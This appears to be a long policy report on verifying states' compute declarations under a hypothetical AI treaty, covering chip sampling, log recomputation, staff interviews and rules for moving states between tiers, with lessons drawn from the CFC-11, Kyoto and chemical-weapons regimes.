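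Some evidence suggests that companies deceived the government. *Blowing It* (2018), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reported evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used CFC-11. According to Caixin, staff at a factory in Hebei told the group that they were tipped off about central government inspections and hid their materials beforehand. Inspectors then checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found CFC-11 at ten. The campaigners said that unregistered businesses made the gas, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*.

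Other evidence shows that some officials knew about the illegal CFC-11. Caixin reported that in 2015 the authorities in Shandong found that a single company had made 1,102 tonnes in less than a year. Climate Home News described a 2016 document showing that the authorities there knew of large-scale illegal activity. In 2017 the head of compliance at the provincial environment office wrote in a trade journal that many companies had illegally bought or used CFC-11.

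The public position of China's central government on CFC-11 doesn't show whether it was hiding production or trusted its own inspectors. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) quotes a statement that substantial use of CFC-11 in China was "impossible" because sales of legal foaming agents matched the output of foam. The government counted 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, with 84 tonnes seized and destroyed. *Study Pinpoints Source of Banned Gas That Saps Ozone Layer* (Fountain and Buckley, 2019) describes officials who downplayed the problem while promising to clamp down.

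By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their pre-2013 level, so the government was probably able to stop most of the production once it tried. This doesn't show that it had known the scale earlier. The most likely explanation is that provincial officials knew a good deal and the ministry either didn't learn it or didn't ask.

The incentive model also applies to companies, with different numbers. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and a company with a 1% chance of being caught would do better to stop only if the penalty were more than 99 times its gain. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production* said that penalties had clearly been too low to deter widespread use. A treaty penalty on the state affects such companies only if the state responds with more inspections or larger fines.

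Smuggled chips could produce the same confusion. A company that smuggled 10,000 chips past another country's export controls would also hide them from its own government, or from all of it except one friendly ministry. If the chips turn up in a defence ministry building, the government knew about them. If they turn up in a private warehouse, reviewers would have to ask whether customs, tax or electricity records should have revealed them.

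A declaration can also differ from outside evidence when no one is lying. The Montreal Protocol allows companies to make CFCs as raw material for other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* attributes some unexplained CFC emissions to this use and to by-products. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, more than a decade after the phase-out. But the phase-out covered only uses that release the chemical into the air, and companies can still legally use it as a raw material. Similarly, if a compute treaty left out synthetic data generation, a state could follow the rules and still use far more electricity than its declared training runs would explain.

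### Weak offices

An opposing view is that most bad reporting comes from offices that lack staff, money or legal power, and that suspicion is misplaced. *Chilling News*, by the American environmental group NRDC, made a similar argument about CFC-11 and urged China to strengthen its provinces' ability to monitor companies and prosecute violations. Jerven, who co-wrote the study of aid thresholds, distinguishes manipulation from error and from the problem that some things that matter cannot be counted.

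Much of the treaty record supports the view that misreporting is often an honest mistake. Albania forgot about its mustard gas, Greece lost track of its greenhouse-gas inventory when contractors changed, and dozens of countries send their ozone figures late every year. Honest mistakes should also include both overestimates and underestimates, and the revisions of greenhouse-gas totals that Pulles studied went up about as often as down.

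But the record is biased towards this kind of failure, because a secretariat can see a missing form as soon as the deadline passes, while successful concealment does not appear in its files. The full extent of Syria's and Libya's hidden weapons became known only after their governments fell. A count of reporting failures in 2010 would have put Libya among the compliant members.

Weak administration is also a poor explanation for the statistical evidence. A poor statistics office makes mistakes, but it has no reason to err in the direction that keeps its aid. The gap Martinez found remained after he allowed for statistical capacity. Weak administration is probably the most frequent cause of reporting failures, but not the cause with the largest effect on a compute tier. The states nearest to a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would mostly be rich or large, with competent officials and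 something to protect. State M is the exception, with three officials and one foreign campus.

How well a country's regulators enforce rules can vary by industry. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. But it considers civil nuclear power a success, where Chinese regulators work alongside international inspectors.

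A government may sometimes prefer a weak office. If State M earns a large tax income from its campus, it has little reason to hire engineers who might find that the campus has passed the threshold. Its officials can then sign a low figure in good faith, and other states will be reluctant to punish them. Ignorance lowers S, so a treaty that punished only deliberate falsehood would give governments a reason not to look. Kyoto's enforcement branch didn't need to show that Greece had lied, because the rules made the weak office a breach in itself.

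## What reviewers could check in a compute declaration

Reviewers need their own evidence to correct a figure that is too low, whether the cause is fraud or an office that never looked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets two goals for gathering this evidence. Reviewers should confirm that a state used its declared compute as stated, and that it has no undeclared compute, meaning no hidden sites and no unreported work at known ones.

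A treaty needs both checks, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the one it is more likely to pass. If reviewers would catch a false entry at a declared site 95% of the time but a hidden site only 10% of the time, State X would use a hidden site. In the earlier model, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, under-reporting is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is below 25%, so better inspection of declared sites alone would not deter State X.

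How much reviewers have to check depends on what determines the tier. Baker and colleagues note that checking a rule about how much compute a state owns takes only a declaration of ownership and a search for undeclared chips. If the tier depends on training runs, reviewers also have to establish what the chips did, which is much harder.

The table lists the main checks at declared sites. The estimates in years come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, and assume strong political support.

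| Check | What it would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Whether the figures fit together | None |
| Chip count on site | Whether listed chips are there | Under 1 year |
| Log of chip use | What the operator claims the chips did | Under 1 year |
| Power and network patterns | Whether chips do the usual approved work | Under 2 years |
| Re-running a sample of workloads | Whether declared work took place | 1 to 5 years |
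| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Little, according to Baker and colleagues |

These estimates date from November 2024 and assume that somebody does the work. In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that most of the technical problems they list had received little or no research. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the 2024 report still presents in-person inspection as the method that states could start using almost immediately.

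### Counting chips on site

Reviewers would start by comparing a site's chip list with invoices, electricity bills and the previous declaration. They would mostly find gaps and arithmetic errors, as climate reviewers do when they check emissions inventories against reporting rules rather than measurements. Baker and colleagues also suggest financial audits and simple plausibility checks, such as questioning an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. They treat both as supplements because companies can forge documents.

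A visit gives better evidence, and inspectors don't need to open every server. The chance that a random sample contains at least one wrong entry is:

1 − (1 − share of servers with wrong entries)^(number of servers checked)

Suppose a site declares 40,000 chips in 5,000 servers, all listed as H100s. In 5% of the servers, the chips are really a newer type that is 2.5 times as fast, so the declared total is 3,000 H100-equivalents too low. If inspectors open 59 servers at random, they have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of finding at least one of the 250 mislabeled servers. The same sample would be enough at a site ten times as large with the same error rate. If only 1% of the entries were wrong, inspectors would have to open about 300 servers for the same chance.

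The inspectors must choose the servers themselves on the day of the inspection, or the operator will prepare those servers in advance. They should pick entries from the list and look for the machines in the hall, and also pick machines in the hall and look for them on the list. If they start only from the list, they will miss any server left off it.

A sample can reveal a problem without showing precisely how large it is. If three of the 59 sampled servers are wrong, the best estimate is that 5% of all the servers are wrong, but the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. At this site, the shortfall could therefore be 600 to 8,400 H100-equivalents, which could put State X on either side of the threshold. Reviewers would then need a larger sample or a full count. Baker and colleagues report that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by taking a new inventory of the whole nuclear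 facility, which is slow and expensive.

Inspectors may also doubt a chip's declared rating, such as the 0.8 that State X gave its domestic chips, because a manufacturer in the same country could support a false figure. Reviewers could check the rating by running the same calculations on one of those chips and on an H100. For a more precise answer, a laboratory could remove the chip's layers one at a time and scan the circuits.

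Cameras and checks at the exits would show whether chips leave the building between inspectors' visits. Data centres already use security cameras, but inspectors would probably install their own. Scher and Thiergart estimate that joint monitoring of exits, as under the START nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, would take under two years to set up.

These checks do not help find a site that State X leaves off its declaration. If X omits only the defence ministry's data centre and describes its other sites correctly, none of the entries for the listed servers are wrong. The formula then gives a 1 − 1^59 = 0 chance of finding a wrong entry, and the chance is still zero if inspectors open every listed server.

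### Checking what the chips did

If the tier depends on training runs, reviewers need to account for the time that chips spent working. Electricity meters can show how many hours the chips were active. Reviewers can then calculate how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip per hour × utilisation)

State A's run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP kept 20,000 H100s busy for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for all of them. But a developer who claimed 40% and really reached 50% would need only 34.6 million chip-hours and could secretly use the rest, so Baker and colleagues recommend that reviewers assume a high utilisation. If reviewers assume 50%, an honest developer at 40% cannot account for a fifth of its chip time, enough for another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At a site with 70,000 chips, an unexplained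 fifth could hide a run above the invented treaty's threshold of 5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers to become more efficient, which would shrink the gap but also give them technology.

Recomputation, which the EU guidelines let companies leave out of the total, can also create a gap between declared and actual compute. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10^25 FLOP actually took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

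Patterns of electricity use may help distinguish training from other work, but they are easy to fake if inspectors rely on them alone. Scher and Thiergart think a government could tolerate slowing training by about 20% to make it look like ordinary use. They propose that an inspector read the code once while recording the site's power and network activity during approved work. The inspector would then monitor only that activity, and would ask to see the code again if the pattern changed.

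An operator could limit training by dividing its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer text questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than a year to set up. It would make some permitted work harder, such as generating video, and better methods of distributed training could make it ineffective.

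Reviewers can check a training run most directly by repeating parts of it. The developer keeps a log with the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model's parameters. Reviewers pick a snapshot at random, repeat the training up to the next one, and compare the result with the snapshot in the log. If a log had 1,000 snapshots and 5% of the segments between them were false, repeating 59 randomly chosen segments would give reviewers a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

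Repeating the 59 segments, about 6% of the run, would take 15 weeks on a cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Both sides would also have to trust that cluster. Chips don't always give identical results for the same training step, so reviewers would have to distinguish ordinary variation from fraud.

A developer could also join the logs of two different runs. Only the segment at the join would be false, and a sample of 59 out of 1,000 segments would include it about 6% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore also want tests that take little compute to be run on every segment, such as checking for sudden jumps in the parameters. Researchers had run only limited experiments on such defences by mid-2025, and somebody may find an attack that gets around them.

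### Asking the staff

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom could reveal a false declaration. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of revealing a false declaration, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government that planned to cheat would therefore involve as few people as possible and choose loyal ones, whose chances of talking would be well below 1%. Fewer people may also be needed as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

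Interviewers can look for accounts that don't match. Employees can also volunteer information, and Baker and colleagues suggest ways to protect those who do. The treaty could require companies to send staff regularly to an office that the inspectors control, for visits of equal length, so that nobody stands out by going. There, employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and say whether those parts are true.

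Interviews are the only check in the table that could also expose a hidden site, because builders, electricians, suppliers and guards would know about it. The OPCW learned of the undeclared cylinders near Aleppo by interviewing Syrian experts, but they spoke only after the government had fallen. An employee of a secret military data centre would also take a much greater risk by speaking than someone who reported a wrong entry at a commercial one.

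### Sites missing from the list

Parties to a treaty could search for hidden sites by looking for buildings or by tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both but relying mainly on tracking chips.

A small building can hold enough chips to matter to the treaty. A cluster of 5,000 H100s and its supporting equipment needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide are larger, with capacities above 10 megawatts. Several hidden clusters of this size could train a model together. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after five years the same computing power would need about a tenth of the electricity. Searching for buildings works better for very large sites, perhaps those with more than 50,000 chips, but State X needs to hide only about 4,000 H100-equivalents.

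Searching buildings also intrudes on people who have nothing to do with AI. According to Scher and Thiergart, AI accounted for less than 20% of data centres' power use in 2024. Some data centres without AI chips run classified government networks, and governments would resist letting inspectors in to confirm that the chips aren't there.

AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors could record them as they leave. Reviewers could also compare the state's declared total with an outside count from sales and customs records.

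Reviewers can detect an undeclared site by sampling from the chip manufacturer's records, because those records don't come from the state being checked. Suppose State X has 50,000 H100s and hides 7,000 of them, or 14%, in a defence ministry data centre. Reviewers pick serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's list and ask X to show them the chips. With 20 serial numbers, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one chip that X can't produce without revealing the site.

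X could get around this by filling the site with its 60,000 domestic chips, if the only list of those comes from a company that X controls. To prevent this, the treaty would need inspectors at X's own chip factories, which X might find more intrusive than inspections of its data centres. Millions of chips already in use have also never been tracked centrally. X could claim that it had resold or scrapped the missing ones, so the treaty would need a rule like Scher and colleagues', under which chips count until the treaty body has certified their destruction.

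Without such a record, inspectors need a tip from an employee or an intelligence service, and then the right to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides that right through challenge inspections, but members have been reluctant to request them.

### Disclosures by companies

Companies could provide some of the missing information about how chips are used. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the paper on 10 November. The reported categories might include AI research and development, safety research, and running models for outside customers. Independent auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

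The aim is to slow AI development, or at least to make a promise to slow it credible. Lifland argues that nearly any such promise is worthless if a company can break it on compute that nobody monitors. Auditors would therefore have to confirm that the compute they can see is divided as claimed, and that there is no other compute. Baker and colleagues set almost the same two goals. Lifland describes his confidence in the arguments as medium. He would prefer public disclosures but does not consider them essential.

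The proposal concerns companies, but audited reports could also support a state's declaration by showing how its chips were used. Suppose a company in State A has 35,000 H100s and shows that it used only 5% of its chip time in a year for research and development, including all training. Even at 80% utilisation, this would allow about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company can't have completed a run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Reviewers could reach this conclusion without repeating any training.

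The reports would leave important gaps, though. Companies organise their accounts by business, so they would have to add a breakdown by country before a treaty body could use the reports. State A's national laboratory and defence ministry, which together have 25,000 H100-equivalents, would not report under this scheme. The auditors would also need to be independent of State A's government, because approval from auditors it chose would add little to its own signature.

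### The cost in confidentiality

These checks differ greatly in how much they reveal. Baker and colleagues consider the location and ownership of chips much less sensitive than how the chips are used, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Re-running a training workload requires the code, data and model, which are a company's most valuable secrets and possibly a government's too. Scher and Thiergart compare the potential sensitivity of these materials to that of the locations of nuclear weapons.

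Supporters of verification reply that reviewers could check this material without seeing it. One way is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. Another is a small data centre where the reviewers would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected state would guard the building and limit what information leaves. In both cases the reviewers might learn only "pass" or "fail". To help assign a tier, the program could also release the run's total FLOP, a single number that would reveal little about the model.

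This could reduce the cost considerably, but the protection isn't yet reliable enough for rival governments. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security technology. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand a determined state. A shared data centre would also need hardware that neither side suspects the other of altering. Monitoring devices raise the same suspicion, because a power sensor could contain a transmitter. Both sides would have to agree on a simple, open design and take random samples apart.

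Until the technology improves, reviewers can rely on direct access instead, for example by reading the code themselves. Few governments would accept that for their most advanced models. Chip counts avoid most of the problem, since an inspector who reads serial numbers learns nothing about the models. This is a strong reason to base the tier on chips held, and to ask for the logs of a training run only when a state's other records are inconsistent.

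## From a review finding to a change of tier

After counting chips and comparing them with sales records, reviewers may reach a different total from the one a state declared. The parties then need rules for which figure sets the tier, how sure the reviewers must be, and whether the state keeps its old tier while it objects. No treaty has such rules for compute. The rules proposed below borrow from the Kyoto Protocol, under which reviewers could also replace a state's figure.

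### From declaration to appeal

State A counts its chips on 31 December and declares 90,000 H100-equivalents a month later. The invented treaty's threshold is 100,000, so this figure would put State A in the lower tier. The table tracks the declaration on a much shorter timetable than the Kyoto Protocol's.

| Days since the count | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Declaration | State A declares 90,000 |
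| 30 to 75 | Review | Reviewers ask to see chips picked from manufacturers' sales lists |
| 75 | List of problems | Reviewers report 11,000 H100-equivalents at a site missing from the declaration |
| 90 | Reply | State A explains, corrects or objects |
| 105 | Adjusted figure | Reviewers replace 90,000 with 101,000 |
| 105 | Classification | The treaty's rule puts State A in a tier |
| 135 | Appeal | Last day for State A to appeal |

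The reply matters because reviewers can be wrong. State A might show that it exported the 11,000 before 31 December, or that a neighbour has declared them. The rules in UNFCCC's *Greenhouse gas inventories and additional information* likewise required Kyoto's reviewers to let a state correct a problem first.

If State A rejects the adjusted figure, a panel separate from the reviewers has to settle the dispute. UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol*, as tabled for adoption in December 2005, gave the enforcement branch twelve weeks to decide. Without consensus, the branch needed a three-quarters majority, so three of its ten members could block a decision. A compute treaty should let the reviewers' figure stand unless the panel overturns it. Otherwise, under the same voting rule, three friendly members could keep State A in the lower tier by blocking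 a decision.

### Four rules and their mistakes

The reviewers' figure of 101,000 is an estimate. Inspectors can count the chips in a building exactly, but a national total also depends on chips in transit, disputed ratings and sites nobody has visited. Suppose the standard error is 5%, so the true total is within about 5,000 of the estimate two times out of three. The estimate is then about 0.2 standard errors above the 100,000 threshold (1,000 ÷ 5,050). If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that State A is above the threshold is about 58%.

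Whether State A moves up depends on which of four rules the parties have chosen.

| Rule | Does State A move up? | Where a state moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Use the declared figure | No | 100,000 declared |
| Use the adjusted figure | Yes | 100,000 adjusted |
| Move only if 95% sure it is above | No | About 109,000 adjusted |
| Move unless 95% sure it is below | Yes | About 92,400 adjusted |

Being 95% sure that a figure is on one side of a line requires the figure to be at least 1.645 standard errors from that line. The last two limits are therefore 100,000 ÷ (1 − 1.645 × 0.05) and 100,000 ÷ (1 + 1.645 × 0.05).

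The next table shows how often each rule would put a state in the wrong tier, given its true holdings. It assumes that the state declares only 90% of its chips and that the reviewers' estimate is right on average, with a standard error of 5%.

| True holdings | Declared figure | Adjusted figure | Only if 95% sure above | Unless 95% sure below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% |
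| 95,000 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 71% |
| 105,000 | 100% | 17% | 77% | 1% |
| 110,000 | 100% | 3% | 43% | 0% |

Assigning tiers by declared chip count always misplaces states that are just above the threshold and leave out a tenth of their chips. Moving a state up only when it is 95% certain to be above the threshold almost never moves one that is really below, but it misses three out of four states with 105,000 chips. Moving a state up unless it is 95% certain to be below catches nearly all of those states, but it also wrongly moves up most states with 95,000 chips.

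Each rule implies a view of which mistake is worse. If L is the harm of wrongly leaving a state in the lower tier and M the harm of wrongly moving it up, moving does less harm on average when:

chance that the state is above the threshold > M ÷ (M + L)

Using the adjusted figure makes sense if moving a state up unnecessarily is as bad as failing to move one that belongs in the higher tier. Requiring 95% certainty makes sense only if an unnecessary move is 19 times as bad as a missed one. If a missed move is three times as bad, which seems more plausible when the duties are inspections and notices, a state should move up once there is a 25% chance that it belongs in the higher tier, which happens at about 96,700. The standards body ISO (2012) describes the same choice in product testing, where a stricter limit protects buyers from faulty goods and a looser one protects makers from having good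 ones rejected.

Demanding certainty would also let a government raise its own threshold by keeping poor records. With a standard error of 10%, a state would stay in the lower tier until the estimate reached about 119,700, and with 20%, until it reached about 149,000.

Nahorski, Horabik and Jonas, in *Greenhouse gas emission uncertainty in compliance proving and emission trading*, proposed the reverse for the Kyoto Protocol, whose compliance test ignored uncertainty. A country would have had to stay below its limit by a margin that grew with the uncertainty of its emissions inventory. This would have tightened every country's target, so they also suggested raising the limits so that a country with a chosen reference uncertainty would still face its original target.

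In a compute treaty with a reference standard error of 5%, State A would move up a tier at 100,000. A state with a standard error of 2% would move up at about 104,800, and one with 10% at about 92,900. A government could then raise its own threshold somewhat by keeping better records, but the parties would have to agree on each state's standard error, which could become as contentious as the total.

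A full count often settles the matter more easily than arguing about certainty. If it cuts the standard error to 1%, the range where reviewers can't be 95% sure either way shrinks from 92,400–109,000 to 98,400–101,700. A state that really has 95,000 and faces the strictest rule could then stay in the lower tier by inviting inspectors once.

### Why 58% is probably too low

The bell curve implies that the reviewers' total is equally likely to be too high or too low. That is reasonable for disputed ratings but not for a state that has left out a site, because it may have left out others. If reviewers find about half of the chips that states hide, they probably missed about another 11,000 besides the 11,000 they found. The best estimate would then be 112,000, which is above even the 109,000 line. If they find 80%, the estimate would be about 103,800.

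Nobody knows what share of hidden chips reviewers would find, and outside estimates of how many there are are much less precise than 5%. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, a more than fivefold range.

If reviewers were equally uncertain about what State A had hidden, they would need a best estimate of about 23,500 hidden H100-equivalents to be 95% sure that it had hidden more than 10,000, the amount that would bring it to the threshold. State A could therefore hide 15,000 and probably stay in its current tier. Reviewers should use the adjusted figure for most states. If the uncertainty comes from a state's own omission or refusal, they should move it up a tier unless they are 95% sure it is below the threshold.

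### What each kind of finding should do

Kyoto's review rules classified problems as relating to transparency, consistency, comparability, completeness or accuracy. These categories describe what is wrong with a report, but a tier rule also has to specify which number replaces the faulty one.

| Finding | Example | Figure that sets the tier | Further consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | State A counts 2,000 rented chips twice | Corrected total | None |
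| Poor estimate | A state gives no test results for its domestic chips | The treaty's default value, rounded up | A plan to improve, if it happens again |
| Omitted site | Reviewers find 11,000 at an unlisted site | Declared total plus a full count of the site | Wider inspection and a longer stay in the upper tier |
| Refused access | State A keeps reviewers out of a hall | Declared total plus the most chips the hall could run | The same until reviewers get in |

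Correcting a clerical error, such as a wrong sum, should immediately change the tier in either direction if the error is visible in the declaration itself. If the state needs new evidence to correct a figure, reviewers should treat that figure as a poor estimate. This rule would prevent the kind of convenient late correction that cleared several states under the Montreal Protocol. The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch screened every question within three weeks and dropped the trivial and ill-founded ones.

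If a state's estimate was poor, reviewers would use the treaty's default value until the state supplied a better one. For 2013 to 2020, Kyoto's reviewers adjusted a figure only if they expected the change to exceed a set minimum. A fixed minimum would work badly for tiers, because an error of 300 chips could change the tier of a state with 99,800 chips but not of one with 40,000.

If the same weakness returned the next year, the treaty body could require a plan like the one Greece had to write under the Kyoto Protocol. Kyoto's rules called for the plan to analyze the causes and set out measures that would take no more than a year.

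States will also claim deductions, such as for chips they have sold or scrapped. Nahorski and colleagues suggested that a traded tonne of emissions should count for less if the seller's inventory was uncertain. Under their formula, at a 5% risk, a state that claimed to have sold 10,000 chips on evidence accurate to within 30% could deduct 7,300. It could deduct all 10,000 if the importing state matched the serial numbers.

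An omitted site should count in full whether the state hid it or forgot it, because the chips can train a model either way. Intent should affect only the penalty. The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch had to consider the "cause, type, degree and frequency" of a reporting breach. A state that exceeded its emission limit lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne.

A compute treaty could apply the factor of 1.3 to the time a state spent in the wrong tier. If State A spent ten months wrongly in the lower tier, it would have to spend at least 13 months in the upper tier before it could ask to leave. Multiplying the 11,000 chips by 1.3 would be a worse penalty, because the treaty body needs the true count to compare with exporters' records.

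Refused access is the hardest finding to turn into a number. Suppose the hall has a 10-megawatt power supply. At 1.2 kilowatts per H100, including supporting equipment, it could run about 8,300, bringing State A's total to 98,300. With chips twice as efficient, it could run 16,700 H100-equivalents, for a total of 106,700. Reviewers should use the higher figure, because State A can disprove it by letting them inspect the hall. Under the Kyoto Protocol, members could mark data as confidential but still had to hand it over once reviewers had promised to protect it.

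This rule would invite abuse if reviewers could apply it to any building. A rival could name a dozen military bases a year and force State A either to show them or to be counted as having chips it doesn't have. The Kyoto Protocol let any member raise a question about another, but only with corroborating information. A compute treaty should require similar support, such as delivery records or evidence of unusual power use.

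If a state sends no declaration, reviewers have no declared figure to adjust. They could start from trade data instead, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* does in estimating that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Such figures are rough because chip companies mostly don't disclose exact sales (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*), but they would still be accurate enough for states far from the threshold.

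### How delay raises the threshold

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. It estimates that the world's total stock tripled in 2025 (Epoch AI). Epoch AI notes that some signs of a slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

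These figures are for the whole world or for the largest machines, and a single state can differ from them a great deal. State X adds 4,000 H100-equivalents a month, so its compute grows by a factor of only about 1.5 in a year.

At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a state would go from 92,400 to 109,000 in about 66 days. In the timetable above, reviewers and State A reach an adjusted figure 105 days after the count, and by then the original 101,000 could have grown to about 131,000. Growth would already have settled the question they were arguing over. Reviewers should therefore ask for a new count along with the reply instead of trying to establish what State A held on 31 December. The choice between the four rules matters most for states that have slowed or stopped buying.

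The table applies the same growth rate to the deadlines of existing treaties.

| Reporting system | Time after the end of the year | Growth in that time | What 101,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, past activities | 90 days | 1.25 times | 127,000 |
| Ozone, yearly data | 9 months | 2 times | 200,000 |
| Kyoto, inventory due | 15.5 months | 3.3 times | 330,000 |
| Kyoto, review complete | 2 years or more | At least 6.25 times | At least 630,000 |

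For a fast-growing state, a delay works like a higher threshold. With a threshold of 100,000, such a state would take on its new duties only when it held about 625,000 under Kyoto's timetable, or about 200,000 under the ozone timetable. The parties could offset the ozone delay by setting the threshold at 50,000, but that would also catch states that hold 60,000 and have no plans to grow.

Even under the chemical deadline, a yearly figure is 90 days old when it arrives and 455 days old when the next one replaces it. A state whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year would by then have more than three times the declared amount. If declarations were quarterly and due within 30 days, a figure would never be more than about 120 days old, and the state's compute could exceed it by about 35%. Companies with good inventory systems could probably report this often, but a government with three technology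 officials would struggle to.

### Notice of new sites and large runs

Quarterly figures still miss sudden increases in compute. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months. A state with 20,000 H100-equivalents that hosted any of these sites would reach or pass the threshold with a single project.

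The treaty should therefore require notice of events as well as regular totals. A state could notify the treaty body when it approved a site for more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, when a company ordered the chips and when they arrived. The first two notices would give everyone time to prepare. The tier should change only when the chips arrive, because orders get delayed and some are cancelled.

Notices of building work alone would miss about half of the growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the annual increase in performance to 1.6 times as many chips and to chips that are 1.6 times as fast, so the duty to give notice should also apply to chip replacements in existing halls.

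Reviewers can prove a missing notice more easily than a false total. If they find the 11,000 chips and a delivery record from June, they can show that State A should have reported the delivery that month, even if they know nothing about its other chips. In the incentive model, this raises the chance of being caught.

The treaty should require notice of training runs before they begin. State A's run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP takes 90 days, so a run that began on 1 January would end before reviewers had finished with the December declaration. If the treaty sets its threshold for runs at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and accepts estimates within 30%, as the European Commission does, it should require notice of any run estimated at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP or more. Otherwise a developer could honestly estimate 4 × 10^25 FLOP, give no notice and finish above the threshold.

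A government that intends to cheat will not give notice, whatever the deadline. The notices would mainly speed up the classification of honest states, which would be in the wrong tier for a year or more if they reported only once a year.

### Whether the change waits for an appeal

If an appeal suspended the move, almost every state near the threshold would appeal, because even a hopeless case would delay inspections by months. The Kyoto Protocol avoided this problem by keeping the enforcement branch's decision in force while the conference of members considered an appeal.

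The right to appeal was also narrow. A state had 45 days to appeal, could do so only on the ground that it had been denied due process, and needed three-quarters of the members voting to override the decision. An overridden decision went back to the branch. UNFCCC's *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011) gives the likely reason for these limits, which was to keep the branch independent and stop states from using appeals to obstruct its work. Croatia brought the first appeal. The conference took it up at its sixth session, ran out of time and put it on the agenda for the seventh, a year later. The members had also not settled which decisions a state could appeal.

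Over a year like that, State A's 101,000 could grow to about 250,000. The change of tier should therefore take effect on day 105, together with the adjusted figure, without waiting for an appeal.

State A still needs a quick way to challenge the number itself, which an appeal limited to due process doesn't provide. Kyoto's fast procedure for disputes about trading rights allowed two weeks for screening, six for a preliminary finding, four for the state's response and two for a final decision, or 14 weeks. Greece's case took 16 weeks. For chips, an expert panel with access to serial numbers could probably decide within 30 days, because it would be checking a count rather than judging whether an office works.

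The effects of some duties can't be undone if State A wins. The treaty body can cancel a reporting duty and delete the reports, but inspectors who have walked through a military data centre can't forget what they saw. Quarterly reports, notices of training runs and inspections of civilian sites should start at once. Visits to military sites could wait for the panel's decision, while inspectors watched the exits so that nobody could remove chips.

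The parties also need a rule for work already under way. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the ozone treaty's members decided that projects approved under a state's temporary classification would keep their funding even if the state later changed category. Similarly, a developer in State A could finish a training run it had started lawfully, as long as it filed a late report on the run. This should apply only to runs that began before the list of problems was issued, or developers would rush to start new ones when they heard that reviewers had found something.

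### Believing high figures and doubting low ones

If State A had declared 104,000 chips, the treaty body could have moved it to a higher tier the same day. Overstating its chip count would bring a state only inspections, so it has no reason to declare a figure above the threshold unless the figure is true. But an honest small state and a dishonest large one would both declare a figure below it.

The difference can be put in numbers. If every state below the threshold declares a low figure, then:

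odds that a state is above, after a low declaration = odds before × share of states above that hide it

Suppose reviewers think State A is as likely to be above the threshold as below it, so the odds are 1 to 1. If 40% of states above the threshold hide this by declaring low, a low declaration reduces the odds to 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance that State A is above the threshold. The chance would be 9% if only 10% of those states hid it, and 44% if 80% did. How much reviewers can learn from a low declaration depends on how strongly states are tempted to hide, and the incentive model suggests that this temptation is strongest just above the threshold.

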